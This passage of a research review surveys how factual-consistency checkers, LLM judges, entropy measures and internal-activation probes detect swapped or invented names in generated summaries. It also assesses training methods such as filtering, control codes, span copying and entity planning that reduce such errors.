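### Artificial swaps and real mistakes

FactCC put only 61.7% of BUMP's in-source error pairs in the right order, even though its training on similar swaps should have helped. On the in-source entity errors that people wrote freely, it got 11 of 28 right, no better than guessing. The random swaps in its training data were often absurd, whereas people tend to choose a replacement that fits the sentence.

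Pagnoni and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from FRANK. They write that, on CNN/DailyMail summaries, FactCC and DAE agreed more closely with people when the summarization system had no pretraining, which suggested to them that artificial errors resemble the mistakes of weaker models. This evidence is doubtful because a caption in the same paper gives the highest correlation for pretrained models.

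The AggreFact results fit the explanation but can't confirm it, because QAFactEval, which doesn't learn from artificial name swaps, lost more accuracy on newer summaries than any other specialised checker. Newer errors may be harder to detect however a checker is trained.

Training on real errors doesn't solve the problem either. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett retrained DAE on errors that people had marked in XSum summaries. Tang and colleagues tested this version and found that it caught only 59.6% of in-source noun-phrase errors on CNN/DailyMail, and its balanced accuracy on the newest summaries was 59.4%. A checker can evidently learn the typical mistakes of one dataset without learning to compare names and roles in general.

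Planted errors may not resemble the errors that summarisers make unaided. Ma and colleagues found that a BART summariser assigned lower probability to BUMP's altered summaries than to its own. Most AUC values on BUMP were between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on an earlier set of model-generated errors. A low score on BUMP may therefore underestimate how well a checker detects a summariser's own errors.

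More recent test sets use language models to plant more plausible errors. Bai and colleagues replace an element of a claim with one from the source that fits the sentence, and for some pronoun errors they first turn names into pronouns. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) extends single planted errors to several languages and tasks and requires a detector to classify each error as entity, relation or whole-sentence. Its entity category covers any statement that keeps the relation but changes at least one participant, so "Shah sued Cole" and "Cole sued Reyes" would probably get the same label.

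### The leading checkers and the problem of prior knowledge

LLM-AggreFact, introduced with MiniCheck, has become a standard test for current checkers. It combines 11 datasets of claims from summaries, dialogues, document-based answers and other text. In December 2025, Si and colleagues evaluated FaithLens on these 11 datasets and one other. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the two datasets of news summaries and the average across all 12.

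| Checker | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck | 70.0 | 72.7 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 75.5 | 65.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| AlignScore | 45.7 | 68.0 | 75.6 |

Reasoning raised DeepSeek's score by more than 11 points on both sets of news summaries. In the 2023 AggreFact tests, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step had lowered its accuracy on CNN/DailyMail. The two benchmarks use different measures, but the opposite results suggest that models have become much better at working through a comparison.

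The averages still hide large differences between datasets. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, while o3 did better on XSum. Anyone choosing a checker would need to test it on the kind of text it will judge.

A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with its grading when names change. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines language models that are given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must grade the candidate according to the reference. The researchers replaced the name in the reference with another one.

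In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer was changed from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". The candidate answer was also "Bing Russell", so the judge should have accepted it. The judge instead rejected it, reasoning that the reference was wrong and that the candidate had repeated the mistake. Such swaps lowered the judges' accuracy by as much as 48 points, from 92.2% to 44.2%, but accuracy barely changed for some combinations of judge and dataset.

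This is the same conflict that leads summarisers to correct their sources. If a witness statement names the wrong street, a judge might reject a faithful summary of it or accept one that silently corrects the street. The experiment used short answers, so it doesn't show how often that would happen with whole documents. It also doesn't test reversed roles.

### Scores that change when the meaning does not

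A reliable checker should give the same result when a summary changes only in wording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers in seven ways. GPT-4o paraphrased them, simplified them, replaced words with synonyms, reduced the variety of vocabulary, shortened them, added an unrelated sentence from the source, and rephrased statements as equivalent negations. For example, "The court rejected the claim" could become "The court did not accept the claim".

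All six scoring methods gave different scores to at least some of the edited summaries. AlignScore fell sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing, negation and shortening. MiniCheck was among the most stable but had trouble with negations, especially in legal text.

The amount of source text also affected the scores. The researchers compared each summary sentence with the most similar source sentences, either alone or with their neighbours. Adding two neighbours on each side raised AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. With a pass mark of 0.5, a typical summary could go from failing to passing without any change to its text.

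Mujahid and colleagues used an automatic check, but no human review, to confirm that their edits preserved the meaning. More importantly for entity errors, they never swapped a name. A program that scored every summary 0.7 would be perfectly stable in their test but would miss every reversal. Their results point to a risk of false alarms and unstable thresholds. Testing sensitivity to swaps would require a second set of edits that change who did what.

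### Indian languages and hotel descriptions

Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, altered names in human-written references in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. A program chose one person, place or organisation in each text and replaced, deleted or misspelt the name, or added another of the same type. If a scoring method relies on names, its agreement with human ratings should fall after these changes.

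COMET's correlation with human ratings fell substantially for translation, most of all when names were missing, but hardly changed for summarisation and sometimes rose slightly. This is likely because a translation has to contain every name in the original, whereas two good summaries of an article may mention different people. Changing a name in the reference therefore matters little when COMET scores a summary that never mentioned it.

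Even before the changes, the checkers agreed only weakly with human ratings of summaries. For faithfulness, GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.26, and ROUGE-2 matched it to two decimal places. A method can therefore reach that level without being able to detect a swapped name.

Word overlap did even better in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study of short advertising highlights that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The researchers measured how closely each automatic score tracked the percentage of annotators who saw an error in a highlight.

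| Method | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| Noun overlap | 0.41 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Word overlap suits this task. One false highlight was a view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, whose description doesn't contain the words "Hudson River". A description of one hotel also rarely has two parties that could be swapped. Word overlap would give "Cole sued Reyes" a perfect score even if the source said that Reyes sued Cole, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for lawsuits or meetings. The result is better evidence against assuming that a complex checker will work on unfamiliar text, because the older entailment model did so badly.

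Schmidtová and colleagues also had language models mark incorrect words in other highlights. On the longer descriptions, GPT-4o marked 258 errors, while two groups of people marked 176 and 154. Gemma 3 marked only 85, and o3-mini marked very few, though accurately. The researchers conclude that these models are unreliable judges. On shorter descriptions, however, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each group's about as much as the two groups' marks did with each other (F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28).

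### How reliable are the human labels?

Given those low overlaps, human annotations may not be a dependable standard. In the hotel study, only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. Annotators seem to have marked details as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use a search function.

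People also miss errors. In an earlier round of the study, 30 people judged each highlight, and each person also saw one example with a very prominent hallucination. Between 8 and 11 of every 30 missed it.

FRANK's annotators had to pass a test before starting, and their labels are better, but their agreement on whether a sentence is faithful was still only moderate, at 0.58. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority. With three annotators and two possible answers, that implies they were unanimous on about 73% of sentences and split two to one on the other 27%. The majority verdict is more reliable than any one person's, and it had an agreement of 0.86 with an expert on a sample of 201 items.

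Labels from different studies can also conflict. While combining datasets for AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that one study had labelled faithful and another unfaithful, and they settled these cases themselves. Ninety-eight of these summaries were in both FRANK and the data from Maynez and colleagues. Across the six AggreFact datasets with published figures, annotator agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.81. The highest figure came from Cao and colleagues, whose annotators judged one entity at a time, which may be easier than judging a whole sentence. These annotators were also researchers and graduate students, so expertise may explain part of the difference.

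Wrong labels make good checkers look worse. Researchers who reviewed the original LLM-AggreFact and its companion dataset found that 6.6% of the labels were wrong and another 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. Suppose that a checker is right about 90% of claims and that 6.6% of the labels are wrong at random. The checker will match the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.934 + 0.10 × 0.066 ≈ 0.85

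Its measured accuracy would be about 85%. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the data, but FaithLens's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is still too small to show which checker is better.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Two checkers with the same accuracy can behave very differently. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, had language models alter one phrase in a summary so that it no longer matched its source. Their test set contains 2,121 such summaries and 2,120 faithful ones. Because the two halves are equal, the published accuracy A and hit rate H also give the false-alarm rate:

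F = 1 − 2A + H

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 53.7% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 72.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.9% | 58.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 87.2% | 79.8% |

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost identical accuracy, even though Mistral accepted nearly everything and Llama rejected nearly everything. Both models are now old, and the edits were mostly subtle shifts in meaning, such as changing "an enemy to the people" to "a traitor to the people". The rates therefore do not show how current models would handle swapped names, but they are realistic enough to show what happens when errors are rare.

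Suppose that 3% of summaries contain an error. If a share p of the summaries is wrong, the share of flagged summaries that really are wrong is

H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p))

For 1,000 summaries, of which 30 are wrong and 970 faithful, the two leading models would give these results:

| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries flagged | 16 | 22 |
| Faithful summaries flagged | 61 | 251 |
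| Flags that are correct | 21% | 8% |
| Errors among unflagged summaries | 1.5% | 1.1% |

In the balanced test set, 74% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, but here only 8% would be. For half of its flags to be correct with the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 25.9% to about 2.2%.

The better choice depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much time a false alarm wastes. An editor using GPT-4o would read 273 flagged summaries to find 22 errors, while one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read 77 to find 16. For medical records, finding six more errors might justify reading almost 200 more summaries, but for a news digest it probably would not.

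Running a second checker on the flagged summaries could remove some false alarms. If the two checkers made mistakes independently, both would flag about 12 of the wrong summaries and 16 of the faithful ones, so about 42% of the shared flags would be correct. But checkers tend to make the same mistakes. All 22 models that Thorat and colleagues tested accepted the same 60 altered summaries. If their mistakes were independent, even one such summary would be extremely unlikely, given how often each model caught altered summaries. Some of the 60 may not have contained errors, though. In a pilot study, people judged that 6% to 8% of the otherwise suitable edits made by the two models used to build the test had left the summary faithful.

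A reviewer also needs the checker to show where the error is. Claude 3 Opus did best at detecting an error and explaining it correctly, with a combined score of 0.49 out of 1. Thorat and colleagues examined 350 flawed explanations from various models and found that 45.4% blamed an unrelated part of the text. A model can therefore correctly flag a summary that names the wrong person but point the reviewer to the wrong sentence.

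## Can a model's own probabilities and activations reveal a wrong name?

A model often gives a low probability to a name it has invented, and its activations tend to differ between invented and supported names. Detectors that use these signals find many invented names but are less suited to swapped names, because a model can give a high probability to a name that belongs elsewhere in the source. Depending on their training labels, some detectors learn to find text that disagrees with a source, while others learn to find text that is false about the world.

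### A name's probability with and without the source

The method that Cao and colleagues developed to separate true additions from false ones uses two probabilities. It hides a name in the summary and computes how likely that name is to fill the gap, first without the source (the prior) and then with it (the posterior):

prior = P(name | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(name | rest of the summary, source)

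The prior probability comes from a general BART model, and the posterior comes from a BART model trained to restore hidden names in XSum summaries. Neither comes from the summariser itself, although the idea came from observing that summarisers often give invented names low probabilities.

If a name is false, the source should add little support for it, so both numbers should be low. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

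| Text | Name tested | Prior | Posterior | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reyes sued Cole." | Cole | 0.0001 | 0.90 | The name comes from the source |
| "Reyes sued Daniel Frost." | Daniel Frost | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Nothing supports the name |
| "Jean-Claude Juncker" | Jean-Claude | 0.70 | 0.95 | The model already knew the name |
| "Shah sued Cole." | Shah | 0.0001 | 0.60 | The name comes from the source |

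The classifier finds the 20 labelled names with the most similar values and takes the majority label, rather than applying a fixed cut-off. Its third feature is whether the name occurs in the article.

The classifier was 93.09% accurate at judging whether the article supports a name. Looking the name up in the article was 92.93% accurate, a difference of one or two names in the test set. The probabilities helped more with judging whether a name was true about the world, where the classifier was 90.95% accurate and the lookup 81.25%. But about 85% of the names in the data were true, so calling every name true would have been about 85% accurate. When the classifier sorted names into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it found 56% of the false names, and 71% of the names it labelled false were false.

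None of these figures covers swapped names, because Cao and colleagues left out the 55 names that misused something in the article. One such summary put a power station in Swansea, which the article had mentioned as a man's home town. Such errors could be hard to detect because a source can raise the probability of any name it contains, as the last row of the table shows. An inversion, such as "Cole sued Reyes" when Reyes sued Cole, may be even harder to detect. To test "Cole", the method has to fill the gap in "___ sued Reyes". People rarely sue themselves, so "Cole" is the obvious choice even though the source contradicts it.

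### Entropy and confident mistakes

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define it as

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. Villani and colleagues reason that a strong context leaves few plausible tokens, and that entropy rises when the context constrains the model less, as they expect during hallucination.

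Entropy can also rise for harmless reasons, and it can be low when the name is wrong. Suppose a model is about to write the first word of its summary of the lawsuit:

| Situation | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Several faithful openings | "Reyes", "Dana", "Ms" and "The" at 0.25 each | 1.39 |
| Undecided between the parties | "Reyes" and "Cole" at 0.50 each | 0.69 |
| Confident inversion | "Cole" at 0.98, "Reyes" at 0.02 | 0.10 |

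The faithful case has the highest entropy and the inversion has the lowest.

Villani and colleagues score a whole answer by combining its mean token entropy with its highest:

score = √(F(mean) × F(highest))

F(x) is the share of tokens in known faithful answers whose entropy is at most x. If an answer's mean token entropy is at the 70th percentile and its highest is at the 99th, the score is about 0.83. Including the highest value helps detect a single uncertain word that an average would hide. On eight question-answering datasets and ten models, this was the best method that needs only one answer and no access to the model's internals. The user chooses who or what labels the faithful answers, so the labels can reflect agreement with either the source or the world. A confident swap would go unnoticed under either kind of label because it raises neither the mean nor the highest entropy.

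Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues introduced, removes harmless variation in wording. The model answers the same question several times, and the answers are then grouped by meaning, so "Reyes sued Cole" and "Cole was sued by Reyes" go into one group. The entropy is computed over these groups instead of the tokens. If six of ten answers name Reyes as the one suing, three name Cole and one names Shah, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten say Cole sued Reyes, it is 0 and the method flags no error, whether or not that is correct.

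Research on binding suggests when entropy might reveal a wrong name. A model had to guess when the labels that link names to facts were nearly identical, and that uncertainty might show up as high entropy. But when researchers cleanly swapped two people's labels, the model consistently gave the other person's city. Entropy would probably miss a wrong name retrieved this way.

Results on text generated from a source are mixed. Several use RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and descriptions by six models, in which people marked the words that the source does not support. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reports that when Snel and Oh tested entropy on this collection in 2025, it detected the first token of an unsupported passage with an AUC near 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. For later tokens in the passage,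 it was near chance, perhaps because the first wrong token makes the rest of the mistake more predictable. Itkin also cites Simhi and colleagues, who show that uncertainty-based detectors fail on errors the model makes confidently.

### Probes for invented entities

A probe trained on a model's internal vectors could detect an error even when the model assigns its output a high probability. The features that mark a name as familiar or unfamiliar suggest that these vectors contain useful information. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations while a model writes.

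An earlier dataset, HalluEntity, labels individual entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, too few for training on this scale. Obeso and colleagues instead wrote prompts about general topics, famous people, citations and court cases, and asked models for long answers with many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers.

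The simplest probe is linear. For each token i, it takes the vector hᵢ from a layer near the end of the model and computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training every token in a wrong entity to score high would cause a problem, because often only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the only error may be the final digits. The training loss therefore has two parts:

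loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

The token loss covers each token separately and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others. The entity loss uses only the highest score in each entity. Suppose a fabricated name has three tokens that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average token loss is 1.34, because two tokens score low, but the entity loss is only 0.11. For a supported name, even one high score makes the entity loss large, so all the tokens have to score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and can later rely on the most informative one.

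The researchers also trained a version with adapters, which change the model's vectors to make errors easier to detect. The table gives AUC for entities in answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

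The training data did not include the medical questions, so the probes had learned more than the style of their training prompts. Probes trained only on short trivia answers transferred less well. On long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, their AUC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers.

The best probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which Obeso and colleagues consider insufficient for practical use. When they made a model stop answering whenever a token's score was too high, reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

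The automatic labels are also sometimes wrong, and an AUC of 0.90 measures only agreement with them. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with the label in 84% of cases, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If a fifth of all entities were fabricated, those rates would mean that only about 56% of the entities labelled as hallucinated really were.

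The main limitation of these probes for detecting wrong names is that researchers trained them to detect whether a claim is true of the world, not whether it agrees with a source. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors assert a false relation between real entities, which leaves no fabricated entity to detect. If Shah and Cole were both well-known people, the probes could miss the error in "Shah sued Cole" even though Shah never sued anyone. They may still catch some swaps, because the labelling system sometimes marks a whole phrase when it can't trace an error to one entity.

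A probe of this kind can also reject faithful text, such as the answer "Mars" when the source places the 2024 Olympics there. It might also wrongly flag obscure names, because missing evidence counted as a sign of hallucination in the training labels. For example, a web search would find nothing about Dana Reyes, so a probe might flag that name even when it is copied correctly from a private document.

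Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of world-based labels but replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They report that AUC on long answers by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but their results table gives exactly the same values for accuracy, which is unlikely for two different measures. The share of errors found at a 10% false-alarm rate rose much less, from 68.9% to 70.2%.

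### Probes trained on agreement with a source

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on labels that do concern the source. In their example, the source text says that Deckard can buy a goat for his wife, Iran. If a summary says that he can buy a goat in Iran, both names come from the source, but the summary wrongly uses the wife's name to refer to a country.

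Llama-2-13B wrote news summaries, conversational replies based on a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Three people marked the smallest passages that would need changing to make each output faithful, and a token counted as wrong if at least two people marked it. The best probes take a weighted average of the vectors for all tokens in the response and combine the predictions from every layer. The table gives F1 scores for detecting whether a response contains any error.

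| Method | News summaries | Conversation replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| SummaC | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Expert person | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Log-probability was useful for news summaries but barely better than guessing on the other two tasks. The probes did best on all three. Their lead over the expert is limited evidence of better detection, because the test measured agreement with other annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The expert had access to the training data and did a trial round, but a probe fitted to all those labels may learn the annotators' habits more closely than a person can.

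CH-Wang and colleagues found that, among the errors planted in BUMP, those that added unsupported content were easier to detect at every layer than those that contradicted the source. This fits the expectation that swapped names are harder to detect than invented ones. But the contradictions included wrong verbs and circumstances as well as wrong names, so the result doesn't measure the difference for names alone.

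The probes also did not transfer well between tasks or kinds of error. A probe trained on the model's own errors in news summaries had an F1 of 0.75 on similar errors but only 0.17 on planted ones. The researchers suggest that the probes may have learned peculiarities of each dataset, and they leave open whether a general signal of hallucination exists.

The vectors can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. CH-Wang and colleagues passed the 13-billion-parameter model's responses through versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and their probes worked about equally well. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses this approach to check models whose internals are not public. A separate "observer" model processes the source, question and finished response. The detector then averages the observer's middle-layer vectors for the response's tokens and applies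 a linear classifier. After training on 15,090 RAGTruth responses, which are labeled for whether the source supports them, the detector reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four observers.

Asking the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. Only one prompt was used, without tuning, and the score below 0.5 suggests that it suited one model badly. Still, the AUC from the vectors was at least 0.17 higher for every observer, so the vectors seem to contain information that is missing from the models' answers.

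The choice of training labels also matters. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether answers to questions were correct, without giving the observer any source. On RAGTruth, these probes had an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.72, despite having far more training examples than the probes trained on faithfulness. The two sets also differed in other settings. Removing the largest of those differences narrowed the AUC gap to between 0.08 and 0.21 but did not close it for any observer. This supports the suspicion that a detector trained on truth is a poor substitute for one trained on faithfulness.

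The overall AUC is high partly because RAGTruth's error rates differ widely between writing models and between tasks, and a detector raises its score by telling those groups apart. On summaries alone, AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.84. On responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contain errors, the best probe's F1 was only about 0.40 at the standard threshold. Averaging across tokens may also hide short errors. A wrong two-token surname makes up 1% of the average in a 200-token response, although later tokens may carry traces of the mistake.

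### Locating the wrong words

A detector that scores each token can point a reader to the wrong name. *CORTEX*, by Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, does this for answers based on retrieved documents, with labels that concern those documents. It resembles the comparison that Cao and colleagues made, but uses vectors instead of probabilities. A separate open model processes the same answer with and without the documents, and the detector takes the difference at each token:

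Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents)

The documents should change the vector for a supported word more, or more coherently, than the vector for an invented one. They would also change the vector for a swapped name, since they contain that name. The classifier could still learn to recognise a mismatch, because it receives the whole difference vector and not just its size.

Some words depend on the documents only through earlier words in the answer. For these, the method uses attention weights to estimate how much of the difference came through the earlier words, then subtracts that share. The classifier receives both the original difference and the result.

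On RAGTruth's question-answering data, the vectors gave a token-level AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on which model supplied them. The tokens' negative log-probability scored about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. That probability also came from the separate model, so it doesn't measure the confidence of the model that generated the text.

The comparison with and without documents accounts for less of this success than one might expect from the headline result. With vectors from Qwen3-8B, the difference alone scored 0.907, about the same as an existing detector based on sparse autoencoders. Adding the attention step raised the score to 0.916, and a final smoothing step raised it to 0.937.

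Smoothing helps because errors in RAGTruth usually cover several tokens. Itkin found that 90% of tokens that follow an unsupported token are also unsupported, compared with 0.6% of those that follow a supported one. But smoothing could make wrong short names harder to detect, because a swapped surname in an otherwise correct sentence is more like a single high-scoring token than a long run. In the formula that Furumai and colleagues use, a single token that scores 0.9 among neighbours at 0.05 ends up at about 0.0005, while the middle of a five-token run at 0.7 keeps about 0.01, which is 20 times as much.

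Itkin's own detector needs no internal vectors. It combines 33 measurements for each word, including whether the word occurs in the source, whether the source entails the sentence, and how surprising the word is to a small language model. A network that processes these measurements in word order reached an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that judged each word separately. The labels again mark errors relative to the source. Text measurements alone, mostly of overlap with the source, reached 0.83, so most of the performance comes from information that would make a swapped name look supported. At the standard threshold, F1 was only about 0.24 because 5.6% of the words were wrong.

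Detectors are worse at finding where an error begins. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to separate the first token of an error from those that continue it. They tested them on Mistral-7B answers from RAGTruth, with errors labelled against the source text. Of the 11,914 tokens, 57 were first tokens, and the best F1 for finding them was 0.28. They also report that a different model's vectors can locate the start of an error as well as the generating model's own or better, even when the other model is smaller.

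Some token-level detectors are not relevant to names. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one trained mainly on errors in mathematical solutions, so its labels concern correct reasoning rather than agreement with a source.

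## Do entity-aware training, decoding and correction reduce the errors?

Several methods make summarisation models invent fewer names, and some remove more than half of the names that don't match the source. There is much less evidence that they reduce swapped names or reversed roles. Most researchers measured success by entity precision, the share of a summary's names that also occur in the source, which doesn't fall when a summary swaps two names from the source. Some of the gains may also come from copying more of the source.

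### Removing training examples that name absent entities

Models learn to add names partly from reference summaries that contain names missing from the article, so one remedy is to remove those references. Nan and colleagues ran a named-entity recogniser on every reference and deleted each sentence that contained a name not found in the article. XSum references have only one sentence, so they dropped the whole training pair. When they trained BART on the remaining XSum pairs, its entity precision, the share of names in its summaries that also appear in the article, rose from 93.6% to 98.2%.

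The model retrained after filtering sometimes avoided an error by giving less detail. One article described a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands. The original model compared them with people in the UK, which the article doesn't mention. The retrained model wrote that the desire for coffee "may be encoded in our DNA" and named no country.

Nan and colleagues tested only on articles whose references passed the same filter. Two other studies applied similar filters and show the drawbacks more fully. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used PEGASUS and also counted dates and numbers as entities, which left only 31% of the XSum training pairs. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) used BART and tested on all XSum articles.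 The table gives results before and after filtering, with ROUGE-1 out of 100.

| Study | References in the test | Entity precision | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | No absent names | 93.6% → 98.2% | 45.6 → 45.4 |
| Narayan and colleagues | No absent entities | 80.0% → 88.7% | 44.7 → 44.1 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Some absent entities | 36.1% → 50.1% | 48.9 → 44.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | All | 54.1% → 70.5% | 44.8 → 42.2 |

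Different matching rules probably explain much of the gap between the precision figures, but filtering helped in every row. ROUGE-1 fell most where the references contained entities absent from the source. A model that no longer adds such names can't match those references, so part of the drop reflects greater faithfulness rather than worse writing.

*mFACE* (2022) filters with an entailment model instead, keeping an article-summary pair only if the model gives a probability above 0.5 that the summary follows from the article. This filter could also reject a reference that reverses two roles, but it removes much of the data. In XLSum, a set of news summaries in 45 languages, the share of references that passed ranged from 69% for Japanese to 28% for Punjabi. Scottish Gaelic kept only 557 of its 1,313 examples.

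### Keeping the data and changing the model

Zhang and colleagues avoid this loss with control codes. They compute the entity precision of each reference, sort the training pairs into three groups of about equal size, and put a code for low, medium or high precision in front of each article. The model still learns from every pair, but it associates each code with a different way of writing. At test time, they put the "high" code in front of every article.

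On XSum, the codes raised BART's entity precision from 54.1% to 59.4% and lowered ROUGE-1 by about 1 point. Filtering raised precision more but lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.6 points. On biomedical papers and chats, the codes raised precision by about 2 points and barely changed ROUGE. The output contained about as many entities as before, so the higher precision didn't come from leaving names out.

Xiao and Carenini changed the way the model writes a name. Their method, SpanCopy, treats each name in the source as a single unit and represents it by the average of its tokens' vectors. At every step, the model estimates a probability p that it should copy a name, then chooses from a combined list of words and names:

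probabilities = softmax[(1 − p) × word scores, p × name scores]

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model picks a name from the list, it copies the whole name, which avoids mixtures such as "Nigel Goldsmith". But it can still invent a name by writing it piece by piece from its ordinary vocabulary.

In tests on four full datasets, SpanCopy raised entity precision by an average of about 2 points over PEGASUS (2.28 in the paper's introduction, 2.13 in its results). Average ROUGE hardly changed. The precision gain was about 4 points on one collection of scientific papers but only 0.7 on XSum, where 58% of the names in SpanCopy's summaries still had no match in the article. On XSum pairs whose reference summaries contained only names found in the article, the gain was 7 points, so copying helps most when the training summaries also take their names from the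 article.

In one example, PEGASUS summarised an article about Americans stranded in Yemen and added Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent whom the article never mentions. SpanCopy's summary left him out. Xiao and Carenini suggest that PEGASUS had memorised his name from other CNN stories about Yemen. Xiao and Carenini tested SpanCopy only with automatic scores, none of which would reveal a correctly copied name in the wrong role.

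Berezin and Batura (2023) changed the pretraining instead in *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*. They hid about half of the entities in roughly 216,000 scientific papers and trained BART to restore them, while a comparison model restored ordinary masked words. After both models were trained to summarise, entity precision was 0.93 for the model trained on entities and 0.86 for the comparison model. Their summaries included almost the same share of the source's entities, at 0.39 and 0.38 respectively.

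The "entities" in that experiment included scientific methods, tasks and metrics. The recogniser that found them had an F1 score of only 0.51. It probably also scored the summaries, in which case its mistakes affect the results too. The experiment covered one dataset and had no human evaluation.

### Planning the names first

A model can also generate the names before the summary. Nan and colleagues trained BART to output a list of the names to use, then a marker, then the summary. Together with filtering, this raised entity precision on XSum to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 fell by another 2 points.

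Narayan and colleagues developed a similar method called FROST. In its training data, each reference follows a list of its entities in order. In the lawsuit example, the model would learn to write "Reyes | Cole" and then "Reyes sued Cole."

The plan alone didn't make summaries more faithful. Entity precision was slightly lower with FROST than with ordinary PEGASUS. If a reference summary contains entities that are absent from the source, so does its plan. But a plan is easy to correct. Before the model writes the summary, a program deletes from the plan every entity, or part of one, that does not occur in the source.

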